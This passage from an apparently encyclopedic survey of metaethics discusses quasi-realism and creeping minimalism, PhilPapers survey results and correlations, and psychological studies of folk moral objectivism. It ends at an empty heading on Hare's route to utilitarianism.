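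On this reading, someone who says "It would be wrong whatever anyone thought" is making a moral claim, condemning pushing in a wide range of circumstances. The opposite claim is also moral, and Blackburn finds it repugnant. "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing", he writes. The standard objection is that the sentence can also be read as describing what morality is, and that on this second reading expressivists must agree that wrongness depends on us. Blackburn does not think there is a second reading. Expressivists can add that a judgment may depend on a mind even when what it is about does not. A chemist's judgment that diamonds consist of carbon depends on her brain, but the composition of diamonds does not.

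Berker thinks the mistake is in the first step. Suppose that classic utilitarianism is true and that turning the trolley maximises happiness. Then if turning it did not maximise happiness, it would not be required, and if it were not required, it would not maximise happiness. Both conditionals are true, but turning the trolley is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. So the "because" claim has content that the conditional lacks.

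This matters for more than mind-independence. Consequentialism is partly a claim about why acts are right, so quasi-realists cannot say what it means until they can explain "because". Berker suggests starting from another use of the word, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", where it gives the basis of someone's attitude. To say that pushing is wrong because it violates the man's rights would then be, roughly, to express disapproval of pushing that is based on a belief about his rights. Berker thinks this is the best way for quasi-realists to explain "because", though he also raises a problem for it.

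### One notion at a time

Early expressivists could easily distinguish their view from realism by denying that there are moral truths or facts and that moral sentences represent anything. Quasi-realists no longer deny these things. In 2004, James Dreier called the resulting difficulty of telling quasi-realism from realism the problem of creeping minimalism, because the reasoning applied to truth spreads to one notion after another.

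Minimalism extends first to propositions. Realists said that "Pushing him is wrong" expresses a proposition, as "The trolley is moving" does. Expressivists never denied that "Pushing him is wrong" means that pushing him is wrong. If expressing a proposition is just having a meaning that we can state with a "that" clause, the moral sentence expresses one too.

Realists also said that the deontologist believes pushing is wrong. For a minimalist, a belief is any state of mind that someone can express with a sentence that can be true. Quasi-realists already accept that moral sentences can be true, so they accept that she has a moral belief, although they still think it is a kind of disapproval.

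It is a fact that pushing is wrong if, and only if, pushing is wrong. Likewise, pushing has the property of wrongness if, and only if, it is wrong. Anyone who thinks that pushing is wrong can therefore accept both the fact and the property. Blackburn's quasi-realist compares moral claims to those of a football fan who says "Tottenham sucks" instead of sneering. The fan can add that if Tottenham sucks then Everton is even worse, and nobody concludes that sucking is a mysterious property of football teams.

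A realist could once distinguish their view from Blackburn's by saying that the deontologist's belief represents the push as being a certain way, because Blackburn for a time denied that moral judgments do this. But minimalists also have a schema for representation. A sentence represents grass as green if and only if it means that grass is green, so "Pushing him is wrong" represents pushing him as wrong. Simpson notes that Blackburn later accepted this too.

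Richard Boyd, the Cornell realist, had defined moral realism by three theses: roughly, that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way of finding it out. In 2015 Blackburn considered the theses as Boyd had stated them and wrote, "I agree to all these claims". Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, asks what is then left for Blackburn and Boyd to disagree about. Philosophers disagree about whose problem this is. Some think that expressivists have lost their position, while Blackburn has sometimes claimed that realism loses its content instead. Dreier thinks it is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the debate.

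A realist may answer that moral sentences are true in a stronger sense than the minimalist's. If she holds a correspondence theory of truth, she can distinguish her view from quasi-realism this way to her own satisfaction. But minimalism is a theory of what the ordinary word "true" means, not of a second, weaker sense, so the quasi-realist will say that he doesn't understand what the stronger sense adds. The claim that moral sentences express attitudes doesn't distinguish expressivists from cognitivists either, since cognitivists such as Copp think that they express attitudes as well as beliefs.

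### The "explanation" explanation

Dreier's solution was to ask what makes it the case that someone has a moral thought. Suppose Judith believes that knowledge is intrinsically good. Realists and quasi-realists both accept that she believes it, that her belief may be true, and that it attributes a property to knowledge. But they complete the sentence "Judith's believing this consists in nothing more than..." differently. A realist will mention goodness, perhaps by saying that Judith stands in some relation to it. An expressivist will mention only something like approval, so to explain her judgment "we need not mention any normative properties". Dreier called this account of the difference the "explanation" explanation. The explanation concerns what having a moral thought consists in, not what causes it, as an evolutionary story about how people came to have moral concepts would.

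This avoids the problem of creeping minimalism because a minimalist can accept that there are moral properties without using them to explain anything. Blackburn's quasi-realist likewise objects that realism adds an unnecessary step. He goes straight from the horrors of the concentration camps to revulsion, whereas the realist first detects a moral property, which the quasi-realist calls a "fifth wheel".

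Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that Dreier's test fails for false beliefs. Suppose the consequentialist believes that pushing is permissible, and it isn't. A realist cannot say that his belief consists in a relation to the fact that pushing is permissible, because there is no such fact. She can say instead that it involves a relation to the property of permissibility, which other acts have. But people also have beliefs about things that don't exist and properties that nothing has. The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. We cannot explain his beliefs about Vulcan by a relation to the planet, but they were ordinary factual beliefs, and nobody wants to be an expressivist about them.

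Error theorists make the difficulty worse. They think nothing is morally wrong, and many also think there is no such property as wrongness, so they cannot use it to explain what the deontologist is thinking. Dreier's test therefore counts them as expressivists. He replied in 2018 that the test still separates realists from everyone else, which is reasonable, since error theorists are not realists. But error theorists agree with realists that the deontologist has a belief about the world, and expressivists disagree, so a test that groups error theorists with expressivists does not capture what made expressivism distinctive.

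### Simpson's repairs

In his 2017 paper, Simpson distinguished expressivists from representationalists, who include both realists and error theorists. Representationalists think we can explain the content of moral thoughts only by treating those thoughts as representing something. Expressivists agree that moral thoughts represent something, but think this follows from their content and does not explain it.

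Simpson later found this too vague. A naturalist might say that "good" means what it does because goodness causes people to use the word. She is a representationalist, but she explains the meaning of "good" without using the word "represents". Simpson first tried to include such theories by counting anything that representation might reduce to. But then a philosopher who denies that reference exists, and so denies that it reduces to anything, would be hard to classify even if she accepted the same causal theory of "good".

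Simpson (2020) proposes that expressivists are the ones who explain moral thought without mentioning its subject matter. The subject matter of "Pushing him is wrong" includes wrongness, whether or not wrongness exists. An error theorist can therefore explain the deontologist's belief as a belief about wrongness, just as we can explain Le Verrier's beliefs as beliefs about the planet Vulcan, which does not exist. Someone who explains "good" by its causal connection with pleasure also mentions the subject matter, provided she thinks that goodness is pleasantness. Simpson points out that the same test works for expressivist theories of beliefs outside ethics.

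| Belief | An explanation that avoids the subject matter | An explanation that mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Striking matches causes fire | Expecting fire when someone strikes a match | Believing that striking matches raises the chance of fire |
| The probability of heads is one half | Being disposed to bet on heads at even odds | Believing that half of an endless series of tosses would be heads |
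| Pushing him is wrong | Disapproving of pushing him | Applying to the push a concept whose function is to track wrongness |

Ralph Wedgwood is a hard case for this test because he is a non-naturalist realist who explains moral concepts by their role in reasoning. On his account, a person who judges one thing better than another commits herself to preferring it. This explanation mentions preferences but not betterness, so the test seems to classify him as an expressivist. Simpson replies that Wedgwood also relies on the idea of a *correct* preference, which is part of the subject matter of ethics. Simpson is probably right about Wedgwood, but the test's result then depends heavily on what a moral word is about, and philosophers disagree about that too.

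Simpson also considers how other philosophers distinguish realism from quasi-realism. Chrisman proposed that realists treat moral claims as conclusions of theoretical reasoning, which evidence supports, while expressivists treat them as conclusions of practical reasoning, which license action. Huw Price distinguishes words that track things in our surroundings, as "table" tracks tables, from words that only have a role in inference. In 2016 Christine Tiefensee argued that neither distinction separates the two views if we accept minimalism. A quasi-realist can say that true moral claims are knowledge about the world, in his minimal sense of "true" and "world". He can also say that goodness causes us to call things good, if he thinks that goodness is nothing over and above, for example, the relief of pain, and takes this to be a moral claim. A non-naturalist realist, however, may think that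 goodness causes nothing. Simpson thinks Chrisman can save his distinction by asking which kind of reasoning explains the meaning of moral claims, but he agrees with Tiefensee that tracking does not distinguish the two views.

### When minimalism reaches the explanation

The shift to explanation has its own weakness. According to minimalists, a sentence represents grass as green because it means that grass is green, not the other way round. On their view, then, representation cannot explain the meaning of any sentence, including "The trolley is moving". If anyone who does not use representation to explain content is an expressivist, then every minimalist about representation is an expressivist about everything, including trolleys. Price welcomes this result, but Dreier does not, since he thinks it should remain possible to be a realist about mass. Several philosophers, including Golub, have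 argued that minimalism threatens the appeal to explanation, though Golub also calls this appeal the most promising way to tell the two views apart.

The 2020 proposal avoids part of the problem. A minimalist can still explain the word "trolley" by how trolleys cause people to use it, because this explanation mentions trolleys without using the notion of representation. Non-naturalists have no similar causal account of goodness. Simpson admits that non-naturalism may be incompatible with minimalism, in which case the proposal would leave out the realists whom quasi-realists most want to imitate.

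A quasi-realist could also apply his method to the explanations themselves. Streumer imagines a realist who protests that "It would be wrong whatever anyone thought" does not express an attitude. The quasi-realist can agree, by taking her protest to express disapproval of interpreting the sentence in that way. If she insists that reality determines which moral judgments are correct, he can agree again, by taking this to express approval of forming attitudes in response to the facts. If he does this with every realist claim, he arrives at what Streumer calls super-quasi-realism. Someone who tried to hold this position would accept everything a realist accepts and deny everything she denies, including expressivism. Streumer concludes that such a person would end up as a realist, but does not think that this makes super-quasi-realism false.

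Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of how quickly quasi-realists can be led to reject a view close to their own. A quasi-realist says that whether something is wrong is independent of us, and that we can recognise whether it is. From claims like these it is a short step to "Hume's projectivist account of morality is deeply mistaken". But Hume's account, that we project our sentiments on to the world, is close to the quasi-realist's. David Lewis thought that quasi-realists could escape this problem only by treating their realist-sounding claims as make-believe, which Blackburn denied.

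The natural place to stop is at the edge of ethics. Dreier thinks that quasi-realists only need to vindicate ordinary moral thought and language, which doesn't include theories about how sentences get their meanings. A quasi-realist could then be an expressivist about wrongness and treat his theory of moral language as an ordinary theory, which is either right or wrong about how people speak. But Streumer doubts that anyone can say exactly where ordinary moral thought ends, and Gibbard has a special reason for not stopping there, since he argued in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) that claims about what words mean are normative.

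### Realists who copy the moves

In his main argument, Streumer asks whether some realists can become quasi-realists, rather than whether quasi-realists have become realists. He starts from a reductive form of realism much like Simple Subjectivism, on which "wrong" attributes the property of being disapproved of by whoever uses the word. On this view, if Fred says that lying is wrong and Susan says that it isn't, both seem to speak truly. The view also appears to conflict with three things people ordinarily think, which quasi-realists interpret as attitudes.

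| What people ordinarily think | The attitude it expresses, for a quasi-realist |
|---|---|
| We can be mistaken about whether lying is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise our disapproval in response to new information |
| If one person thinks that lying is wrong and another thinks it is right, at least one is mistaken | Disapproval of one person's approving of lying and another's disapproving of it in response to the same facts |
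| If we had not thought that lying was wrong, it would still have been wrong | Disapproval of lying in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it |

A reductive realist can use the same list. She thinks that someone who says "Lying is wrong" attributes to lying the property of being something the speaker disapproves of. She can likewise say that someone who thinks we might be mistaken about lying attributes to it the property of being something the speaker approves of being open-minded about. On her theory, the claims in the left-hand column are true if people have the attitudes in the right-hand column.

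She deals with Fred and Susan by making a judgment's truth depend on the disapproval of the person who assesses it, not of the person who made it. Fred, who disapproves of lying, will then count his own judgment as true and Susan's as false, and Susan will do the reverse, so neither can count both as true. Quasi-realists get the same pattern by combining expressivism with minimalism.

One can reasonably doubt that people who say one of two opponents must be mistaken are really disapproving of a difference in attitudes. Streumer replies that this is partly an empirical question, and that the claim is no more far-fetched when a reductive realist makes it than when a quasi-realist does. The reductive realist even has two advantages, since she does not need minimalism about truth and, as a cognitivist, has much less of the Frege-Geach problem to solve.

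Streumer then imagines two communities that are exactly alike, except that quasi-realism is true in one and the copied version of reductive realism is true in the other. Their members have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and make the same inferences. We might try to tell them apart by asking whether lying is wrong because people disapprove of it. The quasi-realist community will say no, lying is wrong because it undermines trust. The other community will say the same, since for them being wrong consists in being disapproved of, so disapproval cannot also be one of the facts that make lying wrong. We might look at motivation instead. When members of the quasi-realist community judge lying wrong, they disapprove of it, while members of the other community believe that they disapprove of it. But quasi-realists have to allow that moral judgments sometimes fail to motivate,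 so Streumer expects the difference to be too small to notice.

Streumer suggests that the remaining difference is unimportant and could be left to linguistics. He thinks it matters more that in both communities, Fred's judgment may be accurate as Fred assesses it while Susan's is accurate as Susan assesses it, which a non-naturalist realist denies is possible. The two communities would still explain the meaning of "wrong" differently, so Dreier's and Simpson's tests might separate them. But it is hard to say why anyone outside the philosophy of language should care, since neither view allows for irreducible moral properties. Streumer, whose own view is an error theory, also notes that realists can use the argument against quasi-realism. If the quasi-realist's moves can clear even an openly relativist theory of the charge of relativism, perhaps the moves are defective.

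### If no line holds

In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier gave up looking for a single correct distinction and proposed that different lines are best for different purposes. His own test may suit someone who wants to know which philosophers need moral properties in their theories, while Simpson's may suit someone who wants to know what kind of mental state the deontologist is in. Dreier's test groups the error theorist with the expressivist, and Simpson's groups her with the realist. The labels "realist" and "expressivist" would then be useful only to someone who had said which question she was asking.

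If quasi-realism can't be distinguished from realism even for a particular purpose, the metaethical categories become much less useful. A quasi-realist can say that "Pushing him is wrong" is truth-apt, that it expresses a belief, that it is true, and that it is true whatever anyone thinks. These are the realist's answers to all four questions that were meant to separate the main metaethical positions. He seems to be a realist by both Sayre-McCord's minimal definition and Street's stronger one. Among the positions in the original table, error theory would still be easy to recognise, because error theorists deny that pushing is wrong, and so would constructivism, because constructivists think that moral truths depend on a standpoint. But the division between cognitivism and non-cognitivism would separate only old-fashioned non-cognitivists, such as Ayer, from everyone else.

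It would also become unclear who has to answer which objections. Expressivists recommended their view partly because it avoided the realist's difficulties, and Chrisman treats whether they can keep this advantage as a separate question from how to define them. Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists cannot keep it, because her evolutionary argument against realists applies to anyone who says moral truths are independent of our attitudes.

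## How metaethical and normative views combine in practice

A realist and a quasi-realist can agree about every moral question, including whether to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley problem. Philosophers who share a normative theory have held very different views about what morality is.

### Four utilitarians and two deontologists

Utilitarianism has had defenders in several metaethical camps. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that the notion behind "ought" is too basic to define, and that careful thought reveals some self-evident principles, including that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), treated the utilitarian principle as an expression of benevolence towards everyone and gave up any attempt to prove it. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), held that moral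 judgments are prescriptions that a speaker must be willing to apply to every similar case, and he tried to derive utilitarianism from this. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), identified rightness with what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally, and he thought that empirical inquiry could discover it. (Railton is a utilitarian only in a loose sense, because he does not think that pleasure is the only good.)

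Deontologists also disagree about metaethics. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), compared the basic principles of duty to the axioms of geometry and thought that both describe the nature of the universe. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), held that obligations come from what agents endorse on reflection, and that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity in herself and in others.

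| Philosopher | Normative theory | Metaethical position | What has gone wrong if someone rejects the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Utilitarianism | Cognitivism, usually read as non-naturalism | She has missed a self-evident truth |
| Smart | Utilitarianism | Non-cognitivism | Perhaps nothing, if she does not share the sentiment |
| Hare | Utilitarianism | Non-cognitivism | She prescribes what she would not accept if she were the one affected |
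| Railton | Consequentialism close to utilitarianism | Naturalist realism | She is wrong about a natural fact |
| Ross | Deontology | Non-naturalist realism | She has missed a self-evident truth |
| Korsgaard | Deontology | Constructivism | She has not seen what her own values commit her to |

The four utilitarians would reply differently to an opponent. Smart can only hope that she cares about other people's happiness as he does, while Railton can ask her to look at the evidence. But followers of Sidgwick and Ross would accuse each other of the same mistake, even though Sidgwick's followers think that only the good of everyone matters in the end and Ross's think that a promise can matter in its own right.

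These examples show that intelligent people have held each combination, but not that each combination is coherent, since a philosopher can hold incompatible views without noticing. Hare thought that his metaethics constrained his choice of normative theory. The examples also don't show how common the combinations are, since they cover only six famous philosophers.

### The 2020 survey of philosophers

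The organisers of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers to answer multiple-choice questions about their views, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives two percentages for each answer, one for everyone who chose it and one for those who chose only that answer.

| Answer | Chose it | Chose only it |
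|---|---|---|
| **Metaethics** (1,719 answers) | | |
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 61.6% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| **Moral judgment** (1,636 answers) | | |
| Cognitivism | 69.3% | 68.2% |
| Non-cognitivism | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| **Morality** (1,024 answers) | | |
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
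| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

The first and third questions largely overlap, but only the third includes constructivism. Among people who gave a single answer, 61.6% chose realism on the first question, while 52.4% chose one of the two realist answers on the third. Anti-realism fell further, from 25.8% to 12.1% for expressivism and error theory together. The simplest explanation is that when constructivists have to choose between realism and anti-realism, some choose each, as one would expect if some use the minimal definition of realism and others use the stronger one.

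The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions. The organisers put the third question to a random sixth of respondents, and others could volunteer to answer it. Including the volunteers probably made little difference, since constructivism got 20.1% in the random group and 18.7% overall, counting people who skipped the question. But 17.9% of the answers to the third question fell under "other", compared with 12.7% on the first, so some people may have moved from realism or anti-realism to "other" rather than to constructivism.

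The share of people who chose non-cognitivism was about twice the share who chose expressivism. Some non-cognitivists may have called themselves constructivists when that was an option, or they may dislike the associations of the word "expressivism", but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

The order of the questions may also matter. Excluding "other" answers, 80% of respondents endorsed cognitivism when asked about it before a question on whether concepts are innate, but only 61% did when asked afterwards. The organisers saw no obvious reason for this. They compared 9,900 pairs of questions and expected some large differences by chance, but this one was still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They left open whether the effect was real.

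No normative theory had a majority. Virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality, got 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, and consequentialism 30.6%. On the footbridge case, 56.0% said not to push the man and 22.0% said to push him. Thomson reported informally that everybody she asked thought the push impermissible, but that would no longer hold for a large sample of philosophers.

These figures mostly describe English-speaking philosophy in the analytic tradition, to which 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents said they belonged. Outside six English-speaking countries, the organisers invited only philosophers who had published in English. They also left out questions from non-Western traditions, which they admitted was a bias. They said it was too difficult to find such questions that worked as multiple choice and that at least half of the invited philosophers would know. A Buddhist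 philosopher who thinks none of the five answers about morality fits her view can choose "other", but the survey then records only that she disagreed with the options.

### What a correlation of 0.18 means

The earlier survey, from 2009, is more useful for seeing which views go together. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports its results on 30 questions, with 931 respondents from the target departments. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists the answers that tended to occur together. A correlation of 1 would mean that two answers always went together, and 0 would mean that there was no such tendency.

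| Pair of answers in 2009 | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism and cognitivism | 0.56 | About 32% |
| Consequentialism and non-cognitivism | 0.18 | About 3% |
| Consequentialism and moral anti-realism | 0.17 | About 3% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Respondents' views of consequentialism account for only about 3% of the variance, or spread, in their views of non-cognitivism. This can make the link sound weaker than it is. If exactly half of all philosophers accepted consequentialism and exactly half accepted non-cognitivism, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of consequentialists were non-cognitivists, compared with 41% of everyone else. That difference is noticeable, but too small to predict reliably what any particular consequentialist thinks.

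The link between realism and cognitivism is a good benchmark because every realist is a cognitivist by definition. Even so, the two correlate at well below 1, partly because error theorists are cognitivists but not realists. If consequentialism committed people to non-cognitivism, and most consequentialists had noticed, we might expect the correlation between the two views to be closer to 0.56 than to 0.18.

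Many correlations have a mirror image, as the one between realism and cognitivism does in the one between anti-realism and non-cognitivism. According to PhilPapers' *Correlations*, the organisers tried to display only the more natural of the two. The list goes down to 0.10 and includes no link between deontology and any answer about realism or cognitivism, although it omits some correlations as redundant.

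The weak link between consequentialism and moral anti-realism may have little to do with metaethics in particular. In 2009, consequentialism was more strongly correlated with physicalism about the mind (0.25) than with moral anti-realism. Consequentialism (0.25) and moral anti-realism (0.29) were also both correlated with naturalism as a general approach to philosophy. Someone who looks to the sciences to understand the world may find both views attractive without inferring either from the other. We can't tell from the correlations whether this happens, but it would explain why the link exists and is small.

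In the 2020 survey, realism and cognitivism had a correlation of 0.60 among the 1,439 people whose answers could be compared. The published list of the strongest correlations stops at 0.35 and pairs no normative theory with realism or cognitivism, so any such correlation was probably weaker than 0.35. Consequentialists did tend to accept a Humean view of practical reason (0.49), roughly that people's reasons for action depend on their desires, and moral realists tended to reject it (−0.40). This view is a more plausible link between metaethical and normative positions than a general liking for science, because it is about reasons. But consequentialism was not even a very close guide to people's answers about the footbridge case, where its correlation with pushing the man was 0.42.

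### Asking people who are not philosophers

Some philosophers argue that ordinary people experience morality as a matter of objective truth, and that this is some reason to accept realism unless someone shows otherwise. Pölzler (2016) calls this one of the most prominent arguments for realism. It depends on a claim about ordinary people that psychologists can test.

Most people have never heard of moral realism, so researchers can't just ask whether they accept it. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, thought that even a plain question about whether morality is objective would mean different things to different people. Instead, they asked whether one person must be mistaken when two people disagree about whether an act is wrong. People who say yes are treating the question as having a right answer, like the height of a mountain, while people who say that neither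 need be mistaken are treating it more like a question of taste.

In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how far they agreed with 26 statements and said whether each was true, false or an opinion. Some statements were ethical (it is morally bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday). Others were about facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), conventions (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) or taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements on which the student had a strong opinion, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or "other".

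Students counted as fully objectivist about a statement if they called it true or false and thought the person who disagreed was mistaken. They counted as least objectivist if they called it an opinion and thought neither person had to be mistaken, and mixed answers fell in between. On this scale, students treated ethical statements as much more objective than conventions or tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. Across three experiments, people who based their ethics on religion tended to be more objectivist. So did those who thought society could not survive without shared ethical beliefs, a link Goodwin and Darley had not predicted.

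In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) drew a different conclusion from the same results. Almost 30% of the answers about disagreement, and almost 50% of the answers about whether ethical statements can be true, were subjectivist. Most people treated the statement about robbing a bank as objective, but not a statement about stem-cell research. Later researchers, including Wright, used the same questions but let participants decide which statements were moral. The share of objectivist answers then ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the statement. These researchers concluded that most people are metaethical pluralists, meaning objectivists about some moral questions and not about others.

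People tend to treat controversial questions as subjective. Beebe notes a 2012 finding by Goodwin and Darley that people are more objectivist about a statement when they think others agree with it. Experimenters have also changed people's answers by changing how much agreement those people perceive. This casts some doubt on the idea that people are reporting a settled view about the nature of morality, since the number of people who agree with a claim does not usually determine whether it is the kind of claim that can be true.

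Whether people treat moral claims as objective also varies with personality and age. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes an experiment in which participants read about two men who disagreed about whether an act was morally bad. Participants who were more open to new experience were more likely to say that neither man had to be wrong. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports two studies in which younger participants were less objectivist about ethical statements than older ones.

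### Aliens and longer menus

The strongest evidence that ordinary people are relativists came from studies that varied who was disagreeing. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that when two people from the same culture disagreed about an act, most participants said one of them must be wrong. Participants were much more inclined to say both could be right when one of the parties came from a very different culture or was an alien with quite different values. Other researchers have replicated the result, including with children. Sarkissian later wrote in *Aspects of Folk Morality* that people's metaethical commitments are "woolier" than most philosophers have assumed.

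Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants had given the aliens the benefit of the doubt. An alien who sees nothing wrong with a killing may not understand what killing does to a human being, and it would then be odd to call him mistaken about ethics. The researchers changed the design, in one study varying whether the alien could understand the harmful act, and found high rates of objectivism. Two further studies varied how unjust the act seemed, and the results supported their view that people are objectivists about harmful acts they think are unjust. This claim is narrower than the claim that people are objectivists about morality, and it is compatible with much pluralism about issues such as stem-cell research.

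Pölzler and Wright thought earlier researchers had offered participants too few alternatives to realism, so they added several, including individual subjectivism, divine command theory, error theory and non-cognitivism. In their abstract tasks, which asked about morality in general, 87% of responses were non-objectivist, compared with 92% in their concrete tasks.

These percentages need careful interpretation. Divine command theory counts as non-objectivist here, although someone who thinks that God forbids murder would probably say that she believes in objective moral truth. The number of options matters too, because a person who chose at random between one realist answer and those four alternatives would give a non-objectivist answer 80% of the time. The results of the philosophers' survey also shifted when the organisers added options, but philosophers at least already knew what "constructivism"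 meant.

### Is it a test of realism?

Sayre-McCord's example of parking laws raises a problem for this test. If two drivers disagree about whether parking on a street is legal, one of them must be mistaken, even though the answer depends on local laws. The test therefore can't distinguish a moral realist in the stronger sense from someone who thinks morality is a set of conventions shared by both parties. Kantian constructivists and quasi-realists would also say that one of two people who disagree about pushing the man is mistaken.

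The question can also misclassify realists. Goodwin and Darley themselves pointed out that whether a moral standard applies to everyone is a different question from whether it is objective. Joyce's believer in castes is both a relativist and a realist. If two people from different castes disagree, she may say that neither is mistaken, and the experimenters will classify her as a subjectivist.

Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, makes a similar criticism. Many metaethicists use "objectivity" to mean mind-independence, but Goodwin and Darley's scale combines whether a statement is true or false with whether disagreement is a sign of a mistake. Subjectivists and constructivists can agree that moral statements are true or false, so the first question does not separate them from realists. Hopster adds that surveys collect people's first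 reactions, while philosophers who appeal to ordinary opinion usually mean what people would say after thinking it over. He still thinks the experiments challenge the argument that realism deserves the benefit of the doubt. That seems right, since anyone who defends realism by appeal to what ordinary people think needs evidence of what they think, and so far the evidence is mixed.

After a participant says that one person must be mistaken, an experimenter could ask whether that person would still be mistaken if everyone had always agreed with him. This might help, since it would be closer to Street's definition of realism. Researchers have begun to try questions of this kind, and some have asked participants to choose between metaphors, such as that people discover moral facts or that cultures invent them. But participants can misunderstand these too. Even the original question may be less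 simple than it looks. In 2018, Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe found that in some cases of moral conflict, people said that two speakers disagreed but denied that at least one of them must be saying something wrong.

Whatever the test measures, it seems to be related to people's behavior. According to Pölzler and Wright, participants who gave objectivist answers were less tolerant of people who disagreed with them, a finding that several studies have repeated. In other experiments, people prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat in a lottery and more likely to give to charity. It is less clear whether other researchers could reproduce these effects.

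Some philosophers think that the variation in people's answers is the most important finding. *Meta-ethical pluralism and disagreement* (van Gorkum, 2020) discusses Michael Gill's proposal that ordinary moral talk does not have a single meaning for metaethicists to discover. On this view, a person may be claiming an objective truth when she says that torturing a baby is wrong, but speaking only for her own society when she talks about a more divisive issue. The experiments fit this proposal but don't establish it, because people might have a single concept of wrongness and be unsure how it applies to disagreements, just as most people can use the word "cause" without being able to say what causation is.

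## Arguments from metaethics to normative conclusions

Surveys show which metaethical and normative views people hold together, but not which combinations are consistent. According to the independence thesis, no metaethical position commits its holder to any first-order moral claim, and no first-order moral claim commits its holder to a metaethical position. If so, a person could settle every question about the nature of morality and still have to work out whether to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley problem. Väyrynen (2018), in *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, notes that most expressivists and error theorists think their own theories are independent in this way, citing Ayer, Stevenson, Blackburn, Gibbard and Mackie.

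Ayer wrote that philosophical work on ethics should "make no ethical pronouncements". McPherson (2012), in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, points out that this neutrality follows from Ayer's emotivism. If "Stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval, then someone who explains this is describing language without condemning anything. This argument gives us no reason to expect other metaethical theories to be neutral.

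Schroeder explains that non-cognitivists are in a special position because their claim that people use "wrong" to condemn things implies nothing about which acts are wrong. But a cognitivist who says that "wrong" is true of exactly those acts that fail to maximise happiness must also accept the moral claim that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness. Hybrid theorists, who think that moral sentences express both beliefs and attitudes, have the same kind of commitment. Once a hybrid theorist has said which property people use "wrong" to condemn, she must agree that acts with that property are wrong, or stop using the word herself.

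### If "right" means "maximises happiness"

The most direct argument from metaethics to a normative theory starts from a definition. Moore thought that Bentham had defined "right" as "conducive to the general happiness", and McPherson (2008), in *Metaethics & the Autonomy of Morality*, calls this view analytic utilitarianism. Slightly simplified, the argument goes as follows:

1. "Right" means "maximises happiness".
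2. So the sentence "Pushing the man is right" is true if and only if pushing him maximises happiness.
3. The sentence "Pushing the man is right" is true if and only if pushing him is right.
4. So pushing him is right if and only if it maximises happiness.

The same reasoning applies to every other act.

Moore's open-question argument is the usual objection to the definition in the first step. The deontologist on the footbridge may be wrong about whether to push, but she doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "right". Väyrynen notes that even many utilitarians deny that anyone can establish their theory just by finding out what words mean.

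Even if the truth of "Pushing the man is right" depends on who says it, as someone might object to the second step, the argument still leads to a moral conclusion, though a different one. Suppose Ann accepts Simple Subjectivism, so she thinks that "Lying is wrong" is true when she says it if and only if she disapproves of lying. She must then accept that lying is wrong if and only if she disapproves of it. Schroeder argues that anyone who holds a complete theory of this kind and knows her own situation has a similar commitment.

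The third step is hard to deny, since minimalists about truth and their opponents both accept it. The conclusion, however, is weaker than utilitarianism. Utilitarians also think that acts are right *because* they maximise happiness, and someone could accept the conclusion without accepting this explanation. An analytic utilitarian can supply it by adding that being right consists in maximising happiness.

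Schroeder thinks that this addition also gives normative theorists a reason to take up metaethics. Sidgwick held that we have one basic obligation, to maximise the good, and that it explains all our others. His theory leaves that basic obligation unexplained. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore held that for an act to be obligatory just is for it to maximise the good, so his theory leaves no obligation unexplained. Moore's claim is metaethical because it is about what obligation consists in. Someone who wants the most general normative theory she can find therefore has a reason to accept a metaethical claim, although she could settle for Sidgwick's version.

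The argument from the definition is valid, so the independence thesis is false if it covers every metaethical position, including the implausible ones. Its defenders could restrict it to broad categories. Someone who says only that moral properties are natural properties has not said which acts are right. But as soon as she says which natural property rightness is, she has a normative theory. A naturalist's category may therefore be neutral even though no complete version of her theory is. (Ronald Dworkin would say instead that the definition was a moral claim all along.)

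### Hare's route to utilitarianism

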